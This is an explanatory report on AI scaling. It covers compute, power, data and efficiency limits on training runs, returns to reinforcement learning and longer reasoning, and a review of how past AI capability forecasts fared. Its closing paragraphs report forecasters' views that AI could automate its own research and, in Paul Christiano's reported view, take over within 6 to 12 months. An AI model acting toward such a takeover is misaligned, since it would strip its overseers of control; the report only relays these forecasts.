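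Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI should have run such a comparison, but thinks these later tests make the older models look better than they were. Alpoge already knew which problems an AI could solve. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and didn't say how many. A fairer test would give both models the same long list of open problems, including the ones Astra failed on, and the same budget.

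Yuen had unintentionally made a comparison a month before the announcement, when he gave GPT-5.5 his own problem about repeated games and it didn't get very far. This was a single informal attempt, and the model might have succeeded with more time or a better prompt.

The proofs almost certainly show a kind of capability that GPT-4 lacked. In late 2024, when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, the best models solved about 2 percent of them. A proof that specialists had failed to find for a decade requires many more correct steps than those problems, and an old model would be unlikely to produce one even in thousands of attempts. Nobody has shown this by experiment, but it would be surprising if it were false.

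Much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from post-training and longer reasoning. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, using a programming tool and its longest reasoning setting, solved 40.3 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath. OpenAI also says that a stronger version, GPT-5.2 Pro, helped settle an open question in statistics about whether more data always improves a certain kind of estimate. Models had therefore begun to contribute to research mathematics before the steep fall in loss.

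Models were reasoning for much longer by then. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that o1 thought for seconds, while the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad thought for hours. The researcher added that the model's success surprised many people inside OpenAI.

Pretraining probably contributed more in 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply before the company's largest mathematical successes, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to 机器之心. A model that can take larger steps needs fewer of them for a long proof, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. But post-training and reasoning methods also improved during the same months, and Ivanov's estimate of one half applies to a general index of open-weight models, not to proofs.

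Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI could test part of that idea by applying the full post-training of late 2026 to a base model with GPT-4's loss and seeing whether it can solve the problems that Astra solved.

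## How large a training run can become

The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. A millionfold increase over GPT-3 would take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 600 times Grok 4's compute, and a trillionfold increase would take 3 × 10³⁵. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach the millionfold mark in four years and the trillionfold mark in less than 13. However, developers would run out of electricity, money and text well before the trillionfold mark.

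### What might be possible by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether developers could keep quadrupling training compute every year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip that many developers used at the time.

| Possible limit | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
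| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate of GPT-4's training compute and about 650,000 times GPT-3's.

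Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the size of training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times longer. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

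Latency, the delay as data moves through the network, is harder to overcome with money. A training program processes a batch of text, corrects the parameters, and only then starts the next batch. Each batch has to pass through the layers in order, which takes a minimum amount of time however many chips are available. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient.

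### What companies have built since

If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI launched that month, matched this trend. By December 2026 the same trend would reach about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the compute of the largest known run.

The shortfall isn't due to a lack of large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the launch of xAI's Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. If that trend held through December 2026, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. At the efficiency of the Llama 3.1 run, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4.

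Money isn't the immediate obstacle either. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But companies also need their chips to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" and didn't expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027.

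Very large runs also create engineering problems. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who says the company couldn't fit GPT-4.5's training into one cluster of chips and had to spread it over several. The architect thought the system would need to cope better with failures for the next tenfold increase.

The leading AI companies' compute can't grow faster than the world's forever. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share started at 25 percent and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Yearly spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

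### The energy and cost of 10³⁵ FLOP

An H100 performs 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and uses about 1,700 watts with its supporting equipment, which works out to roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP, the budget in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, would take about 10²³ joules. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules, so the run would use more than 900 years' worth.

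In practice, the run would need more than 900 years of electricity, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The figures for Llama 3.1 imply about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which would raise the total to nearly 4,000 years. But chips have been getting about 28 percent more efficient each year. If that continued for 28 years, the requirement would fall from 900 years of electricity to one year.

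The run's cost would be equally out of reach. At Grok 4's price of about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would cost 10¹⁷ dollars, around a thousand times the world's yearly economic output.

A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 9.5 gigawatts for a year at 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. It would cost about $300 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, and less as chips improve. A single company might conceivably pay that if it expected the model to earn the money back.

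### Where the data would come from

Longterm Wiki reports Epoch AI's estimates that people have produced about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. How large a training run this text can support depends on which version of the Chinchilla law is right.

| Compute, optimally split | Tokens needed (2022 fit) | Tokens needed (2024 re-fit) |
|---|---|---|
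| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.1 × 10¹⁵, or 14 times the stock | 8 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 times |
| 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 7.9 × 10¹⁸, or 26,000 times the stock | 7 × 10¹⁷, or 2,300 times |

Under the 2022 fit of the Chinchilla law, a developer who used each token once would run out of text at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only five times Grok 4's compute. Under the re-fit, the text would last until about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies that train small models for longer than the law's optimum would run out at lower compute.

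Suppose eight billion people each spoke 15,000 tokens a day and someone recorded everything. Collecting 4.1 × 10¹⁵ tokens would take about a month, but collecting 7.9 × 10¹⁸ would take about 180 years. A trillionfold increase therefore can't rely on human language.

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the data available. They contain far more raw information than text, but much of that information is repetitive or doesn't help a model reason.

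Developers can also train a model on the same text several times. This lets them use only the best text, but Patel and Han (2026) cite evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that repeating such text dozens of times works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. A large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, while a small one benefits more from careful selection.

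Synthetic data, which AI models write, has no obvious limit on quantity. Its value depends on whether it contains anything the new model couldn't learn from the original text. A computer can check a program or a formal proof, so a developer can train only on the correct ones. History and business advice have no such check, and a model trained on synthetic text about them may reproduce the errors of the model that wrote it. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, but they think pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data brings only small gains.

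Models can also produce training data by attempting tasks, as they do in reinforcement learning, but someone has to build tasks that can be scored reliably. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments for this training.

### Why recent models used less compute

Until about September 2024, post-training typically took only a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. If a model cost $200 million to pretrain, for example, OpenAI could match it with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

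That helps explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. The company could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it was short of time and would have needed more experiments and data for post-training. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, because post-training would soon make up a large part of the total, and scaling it further would then noticeably increase the compute needed overall.

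Anthropic has also kept many of its runs fairly small. Kaplan says most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes post-training. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far less compute. Epoch AI had estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4, but labelled the estimate speculative.

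The largest models may have used more compute. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, large runs are continuing, but a tenfold increase in compute now takes several years.

### How fast efficiency improves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that

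capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k describes how much more compute helps, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 series, since each series used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

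e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k varied so much between the three series. If we take each series separately and allow for statistical error, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. To allow for improvements in post-training, Epoch AI's Anson Ho later gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

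Patel and Han found much slower progress in a controlled experiment. They combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor is 44, or slightly less than a doubling of efficiency each year.

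The difference may arise partly because Patel and Han used only published methods and left out post-training, while companies keep their best methods and data secret. Some improvements may also work much better in large runs than in small ones.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the gains from giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning during training with the gains from giving it more time to reason when it answers. He used OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more reasoning, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

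Ord then compared reinforcement learning and reasoning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more reasoning improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning for the same gain, matching that step would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

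Companies made large gains anyway because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, doing ten times more of it raises the total cost by only about 9 percent. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thinks Grok 4 had reached that point. He estimates that a million times Grok 4's compute would take five years of the world's electricity, which agrees with the figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule above.

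Ord's estimate has weak points. It relies on a few charts, mostly of scores on one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. It also extrapolates the returns from early methods over six orders of magnitude, although developers keep improving those methods. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 is more favourable, finding that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Part of the disagreement may be over how to credit the gains from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to make good use of much longer reasoning, but Ord credits most of the resulting improvement to the reasoning rather than to the training.

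Longer reasoning has a different cost, which the developer pays with every answer. If a model reasons for 30 times longer, each answer costs about 30 times more. That is a serious problem for a chatbot with a billion users, but not for someone who needs a single proof of an important theorem. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) adds that some models now keep improving when they reason for much longer than they did on any task in training. If this continues, developers could solve harder problems without a larger training run.

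### Whether efficiency can replace size

Counting better methods as extra compute works if they save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, but with some of the most important methods, that proportion changes with the size of the run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When extrapolated to the larger runs of 2017, the factor was about 77. Someone who had tested the transformer only in tiny experiments would have greatly underestimated its advantage in larger runs.

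An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale and about 3,400-fold at the scale of 2023. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of the 3,400-fold gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better split between parameters and data. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation.

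If they are right, larger runs produced much of the apparent progress in methods, and developers who stopped increasing compute would see efficiency improve more slowly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is small over short periods. He gives a made-up example in which a company triples its compute in a year and measures a threefold gain in efficiency. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain. Over many years, though, such differences could add up.

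Capabilities have also improved recently without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that work only at scale.

However, some of the gains in small models depend on larger ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Reproducing an existing ability this way takes less compute, but someone first has to train a model that has it. A small model's training compute can therefore understate the total compute needed to develop it.

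Larger runs and better methods could together achieve far more than either alone. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 would use 400 times as much raw compute as Grok 4. If efficiency also improved sixfold a year for four years, effective compute would grow by a factor of around 500,000. If efficiency only doubled each year, the factor would be 6,400. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore matters more to this forecast than uncertainty about power or chips. Nobody knows whether efficiency gains measured on today's abilities would carry over to abilities that no model has yet.

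## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Forecasting AI capabilities requires judging what a better model will be able to do, as well as projecting trends in compute and efficiency. Since 2021, researchers have collected many such judgements in a form they can score. The most useful ones state a probability or a range in advance. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

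EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Forecasts about AI are harder to score because there are fewer of them and their errors tend to occur together. For example, one strong new model can break records in mathematics, coding and exam questions in the same week.

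Many predictions also come without probabilities. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals don't show how bold the predictions were, so they aren't enough to judge whether the record is good.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the predictions for 2022 with the results.

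| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU exam questions | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, photographs altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The record on MATH was 6.9 percent when the forecasters made their predictions. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and the actual results for MATH and MMLU were both at the far upper end, where they had put almost no probability. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent only in 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

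The error came partly from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave about a 75 percent chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3 percent in 2026.

The new record came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on the day the forecasts closed. Had it appeared a day later, the forecasts for MATH that year would have been much more accurate. Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so someone who followed only the size of training runs would probably have missed the jump too.

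Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The results on MATH and MMLU both fell near the middle of his ranges. The MATH result was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2 percent.

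He also checked his reasoning. His total was about right, but he had misjudged how much some factors would contribute. He had expected a larger model to add about 6 points on MATH, but the record rose by 18. He thinks much of the difference came from training GPT-4 on solutions written out step by step. He had also forgotten that larger models usually get more data.

### The 2022 tournament

In a 2022 tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments) made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

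| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four errors are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because the same progress in language models caused them all. Still, both groups erred toward underestimating AI progress. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress on climate. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

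Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a program that extended the current trend. The program had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. But some participants also seem to have missed the latest news. In the first round, held around July 2022, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55 percent in 2024, even though Minerva had already scored 50.3 percent.

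### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. The wording of the questions has changed little, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so we can compare the answers over time. The dates below are when the combined answers give each milestone a 50 percent chance of having been reached.

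| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could fully take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date in the third column hardly changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier over the next year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys.

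The gap between the last two columns is a reason to read such dates cautiously. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably take over every occupation, yet researchers put the two events 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. The analysis adds uncertainty too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each person gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to choose a curve to fit through these points and a way to combine the curves.

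Forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to check. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer was about 2054 and that AI seems to have solved one of these prize problems in September 2026.

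### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP project has surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the project, reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI helping substantially to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the figure for 2030 as 20 percent. AI seems to have done this more than four years before the 2030 deadline, and the early date is more surprising than the event itself. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

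Programming forecasts were overtaken even faster. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and older models had between them already solved three, so the panel underestimated progress by less than the percentages suggest.

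In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability instead of the usual 50. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

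The panel has changed its view of the longer term only slowly. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for inventions like electricity and 9 for ones like agriculture. Among experts who answered twice, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months.

Reports of such surveys can also mislead. The panel's first results included a widely repeated claim that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Someone could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

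### A survey that did better

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered it. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
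|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
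| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one large underestimate and one moderate overestimate. They had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the median year-ahead forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024.

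AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a successor survey on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. The survey's questions resolve at the end of 2026.

### Predictions that came too early

At least as many famous forecasts have erred in the other direction, by expecting too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had reasons to be confident, since a program he built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 he and Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer took 39 years to beat the champion, and the 1965 forecast has still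 not come true.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Networks became good at finding particular diseases in scans, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare the images with the patient's history and advise other doctors. A network trained on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's. Hinton later explained that he had been thinking only of image analysis.

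According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Elon Musk promised fully autonomous Teslas by 2020. By late 2024, people in a few American cities could order a taxi with no driver, but driverless cars made only 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel expects that share to reach 20 percent by the end of 2030.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The misses include Hinton's forecast and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The website covers the most attention-grabbing claims, so its score doesn't measure experts' accuracy in general. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic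 over the 18 months to October 2026. Things they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), is the most detailed scoring of an aggressive forecast. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

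The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. The score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The forecasters also thought it likely that no company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. Their grade depends partly on which forecast they compare with the results. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

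### Scores, use and economic effects

Most forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, especially in mathematics. SWE-bench Verified was an exception. Another was resistance to altered photographs, which improved more slowly than Hypermind's forecasters expected.

Forecasters underestimated revenue even more consistently. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" forecast only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Use of AI at work also grew faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

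Predictions that AI would replace whole occupations were mostly too early. In 2020 the World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 85 million jobs by 2025, but Intelligibberish cites research that found no large-scale job losses from AI. Most professional forecasters expected little effect on employment or total output by 2026, and Todd thinks they were right.

These results are consistent with each other if AI can be very good at many parts of a job before it can do all of it. A company will pay for help with programming long before it can dismiss its programmers, so revenue can grow quickly while employment barely changes. A forecaster who correctly predicts a model's test scores may therefore still be wrong by years about when AI will change an occupation.

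None of these forecasts isolates the effect of a larger training run, and most looked less than five years ahead.

### Exponential growth and factors of ten

Psychologists have long known that people underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guessed less than a tenth of that.

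This can explain why the public expects slower progress than experts do, but it explains the experts' own errors less well. Many AI Digest respondents knew that revenue was growing exponentially but underestimated the rate. They expected it to double or triple in the year, and it grew about 4.8-fold, from a starting figure higher than the survey had stated. Ajeya Cotra made the same kind of mistake in her forecast from biological anchors, assuming that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did.

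Todd says he made a similar error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

Large multiples are also hard to picture. In a 2013 study, David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin asked people to place numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs a thousandth of the way along, almost at the left-hand end. About half of the participants placed numbers roughly correctly, and nearly all the others put a million near the middle.

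This difficulty can lead people to expect too little or too much from more compute. They will expect too little if they treat a millionfold increase as not much more than a thousandfold one. If the number impresses them, they may expect a model a million times as clever, although in OpenAI's early scaling law a millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss. Forecasting in orders of magnitude avoids both mistakes, but the forecaster still has to decide how much capability each one adds.

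Low test scores can also make progress hard to see. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, like the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that curve, a rise from 1 to 7 percent takes as much added capability as a rise from 12 to 50 percent. A model that scores 7 percent on MATH looks hopeless to most people, but it may already have made much of the progress needed for a high score.

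### The human range

Another possible cause, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a 2008 essay, is that people picture a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein. He argued that on a wider scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are at almost the same point because their brains are nearly identical. An AI that improved steadily would therefore look stupid for a long time and then seem to leap past every human in a short time.

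AI Impacts collected data on how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the world champion, and Go programs took more than 30. Image recognition systems took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. For board games at least, the human range was wide compared with the speed of progress.

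Recent models have crossed the human range much faster in some subjects. Steinhardt thought that most people would score below 50 percent on MATH and that an expert would score about 90. AI passed 50 percent in June 2022 and 90 percent in 2024. The crossing was quick because progress had sped up, not because the human range in mathematics had narrowed. Yudkowsky's picture leaves out this change in speed. His argument is still useful as a warning, since it gives us no reason to expect a pause at human level, but we can't use it to predict how many years the crossing will take.

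A single scale from idiot to Einstein can also lead people to expect too much of machines. Simon's program did something that only well-educated people can do, so it seemed natural that machines would soon do work that people find easier. But logic turned out to be much easier to automate than folding laundry or driving through a city. If a larger model gained abilities this unevenly, it could be far above the human range in some subjects while still below it in others.

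### Disagreement in late 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, which they had judged too fast that summer. They now think an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will match or exceed the best experts at virtually every mental task by the end of 2027 range from 35 to 65 percent.

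Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites the advances in mathematics as a major reason. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

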